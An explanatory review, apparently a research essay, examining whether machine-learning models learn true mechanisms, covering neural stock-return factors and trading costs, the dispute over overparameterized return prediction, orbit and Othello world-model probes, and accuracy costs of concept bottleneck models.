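| IPCA | 1.95 | 1.07 | 1.03 | 0.71 |
| IPCA, after six factors | 1.86 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
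| Autoencoder | 1.66 | 0.94 | 1.11 | 0.44 |
| Autoencoder, after six factors | 1.67 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.09 |

Gu and colleagues found that the autoencoder did better than IPCA. Here, IPCA does better in seven of the eight comparisons. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because the two tests build portfolios differently and this one reports returns instead of Sharpe ratios. But the benefit of nonlinear loadings evidently depends on how one uses the forecasts.

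The last column leaves out each firm from 12 months before a credit downgrade until 12 months after it. No investor could have known a year ahead which firms to leave out, so the column shows where the profit came from, not what a cautious investor would have earned. Among rated firms, the forecasting network's lowest-ranked tenth returned about 0.1% a month, but 1.1% once firms near a downgrade were left out. Much of the network's apparent skill was in spotting companies heading for trouble. That may well be real knowledge, but it's narrower than knowing what moves stocks in general.

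The adversarial SDF network, which Chen, Pelger and Zhu trained on the no-arbitrage condition, kept more of its advantage. In equal-weighted portfolios without microcaps, it earned 1.16% a month after adjustment for the six factors, compared with 0.35% for the forecasting network. The comparison is rough because the SDF figures come from a smaller sample of firms, but it fits the earlier evidence that the economic constraint helps.

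The forecasting network performs worse among larger stocks partly because its training data included microcaps. When Avramov and colleagues excluded microcaps from training as well as testing, its equal-weighted return rose from 1.24% to 1.51% a month. The original network had used part of its capacity to fit patterns in tiny companies that don't apply to larger ones.

### What is left after trading costs

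Nechvátalová (2025), in *Autoencoder asset pricing models and economic restrictions*, reran the conditional autoencoder with three factors and subtracted an estimated trading cost for each stock in each month. The cost averages 2.75% across all US stocks. Among the roughly 1,200 most liquid, out of nearly 7,000, it averages 0.66%. The strategy trades heavily, replacing about three quarters of its holdings every month. For value-weighted portfolios in 1987–2018, the results were:

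| Portfolio | Monthly return before costs | Sharpe ratio before costs | Monthly return after costs | Sharpe ratio after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and short, all stocks | 2.19% | 1.16 | −1.06% | −0.57 |
| Long and short, liquid stocks | 1.15% | 0.65 | 0.57% | 0.33 |
| Long only, liquid stocks | 1.01% | 0.76 | 0.89% | 0.67 |

The portfolio that performs best on paper loses 1% a month in practice. The long-only portfolio, from a model trained only on liquid stocks, did somewhat better than the S&P 500, which had a Sharpe ratio of 0.53. Since a long-only portfolio earns mostly the market's return, the learned part of its return is the small amount by which it beat the index.

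The model still worked on new data. With a broader set of 153 characteristics, the liquid long-short portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 0.60 after costs. On stocks from the US and 22 other developed countries, the ratio was 0.54, against 0.37 for a world index. These results support the autoencoder, since most of the earlier evidence came from a single country, but the ratios are much lower than the headline figures.

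Nechvátalová didn't replicate the predictive R² of about 0.5% that Gu and colleagues reported, probably because they didn't publish all of their settings. Nechvátalová found 0.21% on the original US data, or 0.31% when refitting every year. These figures are close to the 0.23% that Gu and colleagues reported for IPCA, so the gain in R² from nonlinear loadings may be smaller than it first appeared. The portfolio results on the full sample, though, were broadly in line with the original ones.

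Trading costs matter to an overseer who has to decide whether a system will perform as well in use as it did in tests. They don't show whether a factor describes the market correctly. A pattern in small stocks can be real and persist because trading on it costs too much for anyone to profit.

Choosing characteristics with hindsight also inflates the scores. To avoid this, Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) gave their models a large universe of signals from company accounts, without selecting those that later became famous. The strategies still made significant profits out of sample, but the profits were significantly smaller than earlier studies had reported. They found the same pattern with a similar universe of signals based on past returns.

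### The virtue of complexity

The models above learn from thousands of stocks a month. Forecasting the return on the whole market is harder, because there is only one observation a month. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2024), Malamud, Kelly and Zhou claimed that forecasts generally improve as a model gets more parameters, even when it has far more parameters than observations and almost no constraints on them. They reported large out-of-sample gains in the US market and credited them mainly to the model's "remarkable ability to predict recessions".

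Their method starts with 15 ordinary variables, including interest rates, inflation, the dividend yield and last month's market return. Call this list G. The computer draws 15 random weights w, adds up the weighted variables to get w′G, and computes

sin(2w′G) and cos(2w′G)

These two numbers are random Fourier features. Repeating the draw 6,000 times turns 15 variables into 12,000 features, each a different wavy function of the originals. A ridge regression then fits the features to the latest 12 months of returns by minimizing

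average squared error + z × (sum of squared coefficients)

where z sets how strongly the regression holds the coefficients down. With 12,000 coefficients and 12 months, countless solutions fit the data perfectly, and as z approaches zero the regression picks the one with the smallest coefficients. The investor buys more of the market when the forecast is higher and bets against it when the forecast is negative.

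### Where the forecasts come from

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, worked out what such a model computes. The regression uses the features only through how similar one month's features are to another's. Because sin a sin b + cos a cos b = cos(a − b), the random weights average out, and for two months whose predictors are a distance d apart the similarity is approximately

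exp(−2d²)

The similarity is 0.61 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.01 at a distance of 1.5. The forecast is then in effect a weighted average of the 12 returns in the training window, with more weight on months that resemble the present. Adding features makes the approximation more exact but gives the model no new information.

Interest rates and dividend yields change slowly, so the months that most resemble the present are nearly always the most recent ones. The forecast is therefore high when recent returns were high, and trading on it is a momentum strategy. When the predictors are volatile, all past months resemble the present less and the forecast shrinks, so the strategy also takes smaller positions in turbulent times. Nagel's simplified version of the rule weights the latest month's return by 12/78, the previous month's by 11/78 and so on down to 1/78, then divides the total by the variance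 of the predictors.

Nagel applied the model to artificial returns that tend to reverse, to test whether it learns momentum from the data or produces it regardless. It built the same momentum strategy and did badly, whereas a model that learned from the data would have switched to a reversal strategy. The model had performed well on real data because momentum happened to work there.

In practice, researchers rescale random features within each training window. Fallahgoul (2025), in *High-Dimensional Learning in Finance*, proves that this makes the similarity measure depend on the training data. The theory that justifies random features therefore doesn't quite describe the model that researchers ran.

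### Twelve thousand features and a 12-month average

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, propose an even simpler baseline, the average of the last 12 months' returns. They add an intercept to the regression, a constant that the penalty doesn't shrink. The forecast is then the 12-month average plus the features' contribution, so if the coefficients are close to zero, the forecast is close to the average.

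This also explains why forecasts can improve as a model grows. Suppose the features contain no information at all. In the simplest case, with uncorrelated features and no penalty, the extra error from fitting noise is

σ²/(c − 1)

where σ² is the variance of the noise and c, which must be above 1, is the number of features per observation. At c = 1.1 the extra error is ten times the noise itself, at c = 2 it equals the noise, and at c = 1,000 it is about a thousandth. The model gets better because it stops making wild forecasts, even though there is nothing to learn. Statisticians call the second fall in error, after the peak at c = 1, double descent.

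The test used 12,000 features and 12-month windows:

| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, 1931–1974 | Sharpe ratio, 1975–2020 | Sharpe ratio, 1931–2020 | Correlation with 12-month average, 1931–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the market | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.51 | – |
| 12-month average | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| 12,000 features, no penalty | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| 12,000 features, z = 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.97 |

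The model without a penalty appears to perform well over the full period when compared only with the market, with a t-statistic of 3.2 for its unexplained return. The t-statistic drops to 1.5 when the comparison also includes the 12-month average. The pattern that the model reproduced has also faded, and both the average and the large model have done worse than holding the market since 1975.

Guo and colleagues then paired each window of returns with a block of predictors from another, randomly chosen time. This removes any link between the two but keeps the predictors' slow movements. The Sharpe ratio averaged 0.43 over 100 repetitions, the same as with the real predictors, so the interest rates, dividends and inflation figures had contributed nothing measurable.

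The model is also less flexible than its size suggests. When the researchers used past data to choose the penalty, the model's effective degrees of freedom, a measure of how strongly the fitted values respond to the data, had a median of only about 2.5. That is about as flexible as a regression with two or three ordinary parameters. In nearly half of all months, the procedure selected the strongest penalty available.

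### How the defenders reply

In *Understanding the Virtue of Complexity* (2025), Kelly and Malamud replied to several critics. According to Guo and colleagues, one of Kelly and Malamud's arguments is that leaving out the intercept is harmless because the average monthly return is close to zero (0.007). Guo and colleagues point out that the regressions use returns divided by their recent volatility, and that these scaled returns average 0.16, which is clearly different from zero. Without an intercept, features with non-zero averages can stand in for it. When Guo and colleagues removed the features' averages, the full-period Sharpe ratio at z = 1,000 fell from 0.46 to 0.12.

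Kelly and Malamud also object that Nagel derived the volatility-timed momentum rule from the model's own forecasts. Nobody used the rule as a benchmark beforehand, so they argue that matching it doesn't count against the model. This is a fair objection to that rule, but the 12-month average can be chosen without seeing the model's forecasts. Kelly and Malamud also argue that strategies based on the volatility of the predictors describe the model better than momentum does. In Guo and colleagues' test, those strategies also earned nothing significant beyond the average.

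A deeper reply is that a failed forecast doesn't prove there was nothing to forecast. Zhimin Chen, with two of the original authors, developed this argument in *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025). A large model fitted to few observations inevitably picks up noise. The amount of damage, L, can be calculated from the predictors alone, and the true predictability is then at least

(R² out of sample + L)/(1 + L)

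Suppose L is 0.4. If returns were pure noise, the model's R² would be about −40%. If its R² is actually −10%, returns must be partly predictable, and the formula gives a lower bound of 0.3/1.4, or about 21%, on true predictability. By this reasoning, the paper concludes that at least 20% of the variation in monthly market returns is predictable in principle, although its own models had a negative R².

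That would be far more than the 1–2% that the best models reach. The calculation assumes that the noise has constant variance, but actual stock returns go through long calm and turbulent spells, so the 20% may be unreliable. Even if the figure is right, nobody has managed to extract that signal, so it justifies looking for better models but not relying on this one.

The critics' case has limits too. Guo and colleagues' proof of convergence to the average assumes that the predictors are useless, an assumption consistent with their data. With 120-month windows and a weak penalty, the large model did add something significant over the full period. They discount this result because it appears in neither half of the sample and disappears when they choose the penalty using past data. The dispute also concerns one market and very short windows, so it doesn't apply directly to the conditional autoencoder,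 which learns from decades of returns on thousands of stocks.

### When the relationships change

A model can also learn something true that later stops being true. Coqueret and Laguerre (2026), in *Overparametrized models with posterior drift*, study what happens when the coefficients linking predictors to returns change between training and use. In the simplest case, the expected profit is proportional to the sum of each old coefficient times its new value. If the coefficients on two predictors were (1, 0) in training and are (0.6, 0.8) now, that sum falls from 1 to 0.6, so the old model's expected profit is 40% lower even though returns are just as predictable as before.

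Drift of this kind appears to be common. Coqueret and Laguerre regressed market returns on the usual predictors over rolling 15-year windows and found clear breaks in the coefficients, with the sharpest in December 1982 and others in November 1963 and January 2002. They then ran the random-feature strategy with 600 features and 12-month windows. At the standard setting, it returned 7.2% a month in 2005–2019 but 0.5% in 1975–1989. (The large figures reflect large bets: the strategy's volatility was above 100% a year.)

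The results also depend on the bandwidth, the number multiplying w′G inside the sine and cosine, which was 2 in the formulas above. An investor who always used the bandwidth that had worked best in the previous 15 years would have earned 6.5% a month over the full sample. Using the bandwidth that turned out to be best in each period gives 13.1%, so half of that apparent return came from hindsight. With a strong penalty, the 15 original variables did slightly better than the feasible random-feature strategy, at 6.4% against 5.8%.

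Large models can still be useful under drift. Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, derives how strong the signal has to be, relative to the noise, before a random-feature model beats a forecast of zero. Drift raises that threshold, but a stronger penalty can usually bring the model back above it. An investor can therefore choose a penalty that leaves room for the signal to weaken. Portfolios built this way did substantially better than a simple strategy of betting on short-term reversals. This supports using large models only with a strong penalty, whereas the original claim was that they work with almost none.

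### Baselines and frozen models

Auditors should always compare a good score with what a trivial method would have scored. The dispute over random features suggests three ways to do this. They can run a simple rule, such as the 12-month average, alongside the model. They can scramble the inputs so that they can't contain the answer, and see whether the score drops. Or they can test the model on artificial data in which the simple rule fails, as Nagel did with reversals.

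These checks catch different problems. If a model agrees with a simple rule, it adds little on average, though it might still add something in rare cases. Scrambling the inputs shows whether the information they supposedly carry matters, and doesn't require guessing the simple rule. Testing on artificial data shows whether the model would adapt if the world changed. None of these checks requires interpreting the model's internal factors, and a model can pass all three while its factors remain unreadable.

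The auditor should choose the baselines before seeing the model's forecasts. Otherwise the defenders' objection applies, because someone who searches hard enough after the fact can usually find a simple rule that imitates a successful model.

The other safeguard is to freeze the model before the new data arrive, which means fixing the list of inputs, the design, the rule for choosing penalties and the measure of success. The coefficients can still change, as they did in Gu's rerun, which kept refitting the networks on a schedule. Each of these four choices has let hindsight into an apparently out-of-sample test. For example, the stock models used famous characteristics, a penalty of 1,000 was picked from the full sample, and a bandwidth was chosen that suited the period.

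Waiting for new data can take a long time. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of S needs about 4/S² years for its average return to be two standard errors above zero. That would be a little over two years at the four-layer network's original Sharpe ratio of 1.35, and about 37 years at the autoencoder's 0.33 for liquid stocks after trading costs.

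## What do models learn when the true mechanism is known?

Nobody knows the true factors behind stock returns, so market data can show that a learned factor predicts well, but not whether it matches the mechanism that produced the data. Researchers can check this when they generate the data themselves. In experiments with simulated planets and board games, neural networks predict almost perfectly but don't extrapolate as the true mechanism would. In the best-studied case, a single design choice determined whether a network mainly represented the force of gravity or the shape of the orbit, and the network that represented the shape made better long-range predictions.

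### The inductive bias probe

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to test whether a trained network has learned a given mechanism. The paper describes the mechanism as a set of states and a rule that assigns each input to one of them. For a planet and its sun, the state consists of their masses, relative position and relative velocity. The test gives the network only a few examples of a new task. These leave most answers open, so the network has to extrapolate, and the way it tends to extrapolate is its inductive bias. If it has learned the mechanism, it should give the same answer for inputs in the same state.

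Suppose a counter starts at the first of five positions on a line, and each step is left, right or stay. The sequences right-right-left and right-stay-stay both end at position 2, so they are in the same state. A network first trains on millions of such steps by predicting the next one. The experimenters then give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network (continue its training) on 100 labelled examples. They repeat this with 100 sets of random labels and calculate two scores from the predictions on other sequences:

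R-IB = share of same-state pairs that get the same prediction

D-IB = 1 − share of different-state pairs that get the same prediction

Both scores, R-IB and D-IB, are rescaled so that 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The test needs both because a network that always predicts 1 would have a perfect R-IB score but score 0 on D-IB. When states vary continuously, as they do for planets, Vafa and colleagues compare the network's extrapolations with those of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state.

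Unlike a linear probe, this test uses only the network's predictions. The scores depend only on which inputs share a state, so rotating or relabelling the state variables makes no difference. The main limitation is that someone has to propose the mechanism. A low score shows that the network doesn't extrapolate by that mechanism, but not what it does instead.

### Lattices and Othello

Vafa and colleagues ran the test on the five-position line and on Othello, a two-player game on an 8×8 board where the state is the arrangement of pieces. They trained five kinds of network, including the transformer, the design behind most language models. After training, each network's top prediction was a legal move every time on the line and at least 99% of the time in Othello. The scores on the new tasks were much lower:

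| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

A transformer that had never trained on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by this measure 20 million games of training brought no improvement.

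The networks seem to have learned a variable coarser than the board. Two different Othello boards can allow the same next moves, and a network that only has to predict legal moves doesn't need to tell them apart. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones, and all five networks scored lower on the pairs with the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to reproduce the board, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right.

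Training can help a network with other tasks even when its score is low. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks to predict which colour has more pieces on the board. The transformer trained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time, against 75.4% for an untrained one. They report correlations of 0.48 to 0.96, without signs, between accuracy on three such tasks and the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB), and conclude that networks with a better inductive bias transfer better. Recomputing the correlations from the published scores of all ten networks, trained and untrained, gives the same sizes with a negative sign, largely because one untrained network has an extreme ratio, so they don't support that conclusion.

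### A network that predicts orbits

In their main experiment, on gravity, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting a star and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the next position. Its R² on new solar systems was above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet stays put.

The network did badly when the new task was to predict simple functions of the planets' masses, positions and velocities. It gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar ones. Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the gravitational force, using about 9,000 solar systems. They ran a symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five random samples of the predictions. Newton's law is

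F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each sample and never this one. Two of the five were

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

The first doesn't contain the distance, and it can't vary by more than a factor of two, because cos(cos x) always lies between 0.54 and 1. The simulated orbits range in size from 0.3 to 42 times the Earth's distance from the sun, and over that range Newton's force changes by a factor of nearly 20,000.

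The experiment shows that the fine-tuned network's predictions don't follow Newton's law, since the same formula search recovered that law all five times from the predictions of an oracle with the true state. Vafa and colleagues also infer that the network behaves as if it had a separate law for each sample, but the formulas don't show this. All five describe the same function, because all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network. If no short formula fits that function, the search can return a different poorly fitting formula each time.

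A smaller test on three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also gave mostly poor results. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, but was not told that those ten values were forces.

### Fine-tuning can erase what it is meant to measure

Fine-tuning changes the network, so a bad result could mean that the network never represented force or that fine-tuning overwrote the representation. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue for the second explanation. They rebuilt the orbit network, froze it, and trained a linear probe to read the force from its activations. They then compared the probe with fine-tuning on 50 test sets whose conditions, such as the mass of the star, lay outside the training range:

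| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw inputs | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

After fine-tuning, the planet's speed and its distance from the star were harder to read from the network, while the star's mass was as easy to read as before. Internò and colleagues blame the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. With so little variety, the network could reduce its error without representing the planet's motion.

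This explains part of the original result. Vafa and colleagues used a single star, our sun, when they fine-tuned the network to predict the direction of the force, but for the force formulas they used thousands of systems, with stars from 0.5 to 5 times the sun's mass. The frozen probe also succeeds only approximately. Its correlation of 0.91 accounts for at most 83% of the variance, and the formula that Internò and colleagues extracted has a 1/r² term plus a leftover that depends on distance and star mass.

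Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more from its original training than it did. In a simulation of supernovae, none of the networks that Internò and colleagues trained predicted well, and the frozen probe's average error was 140%. Fine-tuning the whole network cut the error to 18%, because the extra training taught it the answer. A frozen probe can show an auditor what information is readable from a network, but not whether the network uses it. Results after fine-tuning reflect both what the network had already learned and what fine-tuning taught it.

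### Ellipses and forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) changed the orbit network's design one step at a time to find out what it uses to make its predictions, if not force.

They first changed how the network represents space. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, like a word. These symbols don't encode that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501, so the network has to learn the layout of space from data. In a simpler test on sine waves, 128 bins gave a more accurate layout than 7,000 when training data were scarce.

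Predicting the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids the problem, but each prediction becomes an input to the next, so small errors grow until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues therefore added random noise to the past positions during training, which teaches the network to correct such errors. With the right amount of noise, this version beat the one with bins for every amount of training data. Without noise, the version with bins could still do better when data were plentiful, which may be why Vafa and colleagues found that bins worked better.

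These changes did not produce a force-based network. That took a change to the context length, the number of past positions that the network receives. Newton's laws need only two:

xₜ₊₁ ≈ 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁ + aΔt²

Here x is the planet's position, Δt is the time step and a is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 around a sun at the origin. One step ago it was at (0.995, −0.100), and now it is at (1, 0). Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.005, 0.100). If gravity pulls it 0.010 towards the sun, it arrives at (0.995, 0.100), which is back on the circle.

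Johannes Kepler's older description needs no forces. A planet moves on an ellipse with the sun at one focus, so a network could fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it. Two positions don't determine the ellipse by geometry alone, but 100 determine it very well. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for the force and for the ellipse's parameters, which are the lengths of its axes and a vector along the longer one:

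| Context length | R² for force | R² for ellipse parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

An R² of 0.9 leaves a hundred times as much variance unexplained as 0.999. It is also less impressive than it sounds, because the force on a circular orbit is a fixed multiple of the position, so a probe can recover much of the force from any network that tracks the planet's position. Between the two extremes, the representation shifted steadily from force to ellipse as the context grew.

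The networks with longer contexts also made smaller errors when predicting many steps ahead. Liu and colleagues explain that an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. With only two points, noise has a larger effect. If each position has an independent error of size s, the straight-line part of the formula above, 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁, has an error of √5 s, about 2.2s, and the next prediction uses the result. Fitting an ellipse to 100 points averages out most of the errors.

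Both sets of variables correctly describe the orbit. They are nonlinear functions of the same state, so a rotation can't turn one into the other, and they would look different if we compared their spans. The set further from Newton's account predicts better under the training conditions. Which set the network learns depends on the number of past positions it is given, which an engineer might choose based on cost. An auditor who probed the better predictor only for force would conclude that it had learned Newton's mechanism imperfectly and miss that it had learned Kepler's almost exactly.

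The abstract of the paper's conference version overstates the case when it says the correct law is "impossible to learn" without built-in assumptions of this kind, since Internò and colleagues found an approximate version of the force in a network without them.

### Would the force-based network cope better with new conditions?

Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that computes forces could handle situations unlike any in its training data, while one that fits curves could not, but they don't test this. The argument resembles the Lucas critique, since a planet follows an ellipse only under certain conditions. If a second heavy star were added, the planet would no longer follow an ellipse, although the pull of each star would still obey Newton's law. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the paper, Ziming Liu makes a similar point about chaotic motion, where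 fitting a simple curve fails. Liu also argues that when a network has only one task, many different internal models can do it equally well, and that more varied tasks would narrow the choice.

The two-position network may not do better, though, for two reasons. It trained with a single attracting body, so it may not add up the pulls of two. It also can't detect a heavier star, because two positions give only the planet's speed and direction. It would need a third to measure how sharply the path bends, which depends on the strength of the star's gravity. A network with a longer context could in principle infer that strength from the orbit. Newton's law covers both cases, but a network that computes the force correctly in familiar conditions has not necessarily learned the whole law.

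The closest published test is in *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026). They added different kinds of physical structure to a similar orbit network and then changed the conditions, though they didn't compare ellipse-based with force-based networks. One version included a module that works out each body's next move from the relative positions and motions of the others. Another had an extra training task, to predict how the network's internal representation of a planet changes from one moment to the next. In ordinary conditions, the first had a squared position error of 0.063 and the second 0.140 (in squared Earth–sun distances). On very elongated orbits and in longer forecasts, the second did best. The ranking in the usual test was therefore a poor guide to the ranking under harder conditions, even though the training data included orbits this elongated.

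The extra task also made forces easier to learn. Christou and colleagues fine-tuned each network on 25 force values per orbit and scored how closely its predicted force directions matched the true ones, with 1 being a perfect match. The network with the extra task scored 0.54, against 0.34 for the plain one. When they doubled the star's mass without retraining, the scores fell to 0.41 and 0.27. Each score comes from a single training run. The module for relative motion reduced position errors by more than two thirds but made the planets' angular momentum, which should stay constant, drift more.

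The only test of context length itself was flawed. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) trained transformers on simple equations that can settle into a repeating cycle or become chaotic. On one of these equations, the logistic map, a transformer given four past states matched the correct cycle length in 73.7% of cases, compared with 24.5% for one given 255. But 255 states is far more than the transformer received in training, and it also failed under familiar conditions, so the paper warns against treating this result as evidence that long contexts are worse.

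The clearest success comes from a model with part of the mechanism built in. *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models* (2026) describes a fluid model trained at a gravity of 1.0 and tested at 1.5. Its error was about 7 × 10⁻¹¹ at both values. A control without the built-in structure had an error of 3 × 10⁻⁵ at 1.0 and 1.06 at 1.5. In a second test, the researchers reversed a particle's electric charge, which should reverse its direction of rotation. The structured model got this right in all ten training runs, while one control did so in two runs and another in one. The controls had trained only on particles that rotate one way, and kept predicting that direction. The paper explains that the charge multiplies the force in the structured model's equations, so the reversal follows from the design, not the data. This supports using a known law as a constraint, as in the no-arbitrage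 models of stock returns, but it doesn't show that a network that happens to learn forces will extrapolate as well.

A model may have learned the mechanism even if its predictions fail under new conditions. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained six video models to predict how a hanging object swings when an earthquake shakes its support. When the object was released from a steep angle, five of the six predicted the motion correctly after seeing two seconds of video, but only one did so from a single frame. The other four could reproduce the motion but couldn't work out the starting state from one image.

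### Physics equations in tables

Forecasting from tables is closer to what many deployed systems do, and here too, success within the familiar range is weak evidence that a model has learned the mechanism. In *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?*, Tenachi, Hezaveh and colleagues (2026) tested four models that fill in missing table entries much as a language model fills in text. They generated data from 316 physics equations and compared these models with six conventional methods trained separately on each table. The tabular models ranked first overall, although none had trained on a physical law.

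Outside the sampled range, all the methods did badly, so the differences between them shrank. In one illustration, the models received 200 exact measurements of a damped oscillation, a swing that gradually dies down, and had to continue it. All four stopped following the oscillation within about half a cycle and flattened out. Two of them settled near the point where the real oscillation comes to rest, so their long-run average was about right even though they had missed the mechanism. The two conventional methods in this illustration also flattened out, so the failure isn't limited to large pretrained models.

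Tenachi and colleagues also looked for signs that the models use physical units. Units can reduce the number of variables in a problem. The period of a small pendulum swing might depend on the pendulum's length, its mass and the strength of gravity, but the only combination of these that gives a time is a multiple of √(length/gravity). A physicist can therefore rule out mass without measuring anything, and then needs only one measurement to find the multiple. If the models used units this way, their errors should depend on how many variables remain after the reduction. Instead, the errors varied with the number of columns in the table. The best model did have its largest lead on problems that units determine completely, but these are all simple power laws, which are probably easier to fit anyway.

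## What does it cost to insist on factors that people can read?

In recent tests on images, models that had to predict through named concepts lost between almost zero and 12 percentage points of accuracy. A small loss doesn't prove that limiting a model to readable concepts barely reduces accuracy, because many of these models also use information that their named concepts don't express. In finance, the reported gains from two attempts to make neural factors readable are too small to distinguish from noise.

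### Readable, faithful and conforming

People who call a factor "interpretable" may mean different things. A factor is readable if people can say what it is. It is faithful if that description matches what the model computes, and conforming if it matches the experts' theory.

| Factor | Readable | Faithful | Conforming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fama and French's value factor | yes | yes | yes |
| Growth in inventories, as mined from data in 1980 | yes | yes | no |
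| A "curved beak" score that really responds to the bird's species | yes | no | yes |
| A factor from the conditional autoencoder | no | no description to check | obeys no-arbitrage, but isn't on the experts' list |

The beak score is the most dangerous of these for an overseer, because its familiar name gives nobody a reason to check it.

### How a concept bottleneck works

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to turn almost any neural network into a concept bottleneck model. They resize one layer so that it has one unit per concept, and train each unit to match labels that people have supplied. The model then works in two steps:

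ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is the input, such as an X-ray, ĉ is the list of concept scores, and ŷ is the prediction. The second step receives only the scores. Joint training minimizes

L(ŷ, y) + λ Σⱼ L(ĉⱼ, cⱼ)

where L measures error, y is the right answer and cⱼ is the true label for concept j. A large λ keeps the scores close to the labels. With λ near zero, the network can use the concept layer for anything that helps it predict.

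A person can correct a concept and see what changes. Suppose a simple model grades knee arthritis as 0.2 + 1.5 × (bone spur) + 1.0 × (narrowed joint). It scores the spur at 0.8 and the narrowing at 0.3, which gives a grade of 1.7. If a radiologist sees that the "spur" is a flaw in the image and sets its score to 0, the grade falls to 0.5.

On knee X-rays, replacing two of the ten concept scores with their true values cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. But when Koh and colleagues set λ too low, the scores no longer matched the concepts they were named after, and correcting them made predictions slightly worse.

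### How large is the accuracy gap?

On the knee X-rays there was no gap. The bottleneck model had an error of 0.418, against 0.441 for an unrestricted network, and one version needed only about a quarter of the data to match that network. But radiologists use those same ten concepts to assign the grade, so the list leaves out little that matters. The other results are less uniform:

| Task | Unrestricted accuracy | Bottleneck accuracy |
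|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species (2020) | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Bird species, backgrounds changed after training (2020) | 37.3% | 51.8% |
| ImageNet100, everyday objects (2026) | 91.3% | 85.5% |
| Places365, types of scene (2026) | 47.3% | 35.4% |
| ImageNet100, stronger image network (2026) | 96.6% | 96.1% |

The bird results come from Koh and colleagues. For the second row, they gave each species its own kind of background in training and then shuffled the backgrounds. The bottleneck did better because several species share each concept, so the concept appears against many backgrounds. Koh and colleagues caution that an arbitrary list of concepts wouldn't have this advantage.

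The 2026 figures come from *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues). Its unrestricted model is a linear classifier on the same image network's activations. A vision-language model scores how well each concept's name fits each picture. Switching to a different vision-language model while keeping the older image network cut the ImageNet100 gap from 5.8 points to 1.2. Much of that gap therefore came from the quality of the concept scores. *AnyBottle* (2026), which selects its concepts automatically, matched an unrestricted model on most of six image datasets and came within two points on two others.

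In these newer systems, software usually proposes the concepts. For ImageNet100 and Places365, Tapli and colleagues used lists written by the language model GPT-3. The concepts are readable, but no expert chose them, so an overseer who insists on a profession's own vocabulary might lose more accuracy than these figures suggest.

### Accuracy that the concepts can't explain

A bottleneck leaks when its concept scores carry information that the concepts themselves don't contain. Suppose a network scores "yellow beak" at 0.91 for every bird of one species and 0.93 for every bird of another. A person reads both as "yes", but the second step can tell the species apart by the second decimal. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines task leakage as

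I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where I is mutual information, meaning how much one variable reveals about another. The model's score Ĉ reveals more about the answer Y than the true concept C does.

Tapli and colleagues found that some models scored above 85% on ImageNet100 even when their "concepts" were random strings of letters. Like many recent designs, these models compute the concept scores by multiplying the activations a by a matrix W₁, and the prediction by multiplying the scores by W₂. Since W₂(W₁a) = (W₂W₁)a, the two steps amount to one linear classifier, and with enough concepts their names make no difference. Adding a nonlinear step before the scores made the names matter, and random strings then lowered accuracy by about 25 points. Accuracy was still roughly 60%, compared with 1% for guessing, so even the scores for meaningless strings carried a lot of information about the picture.

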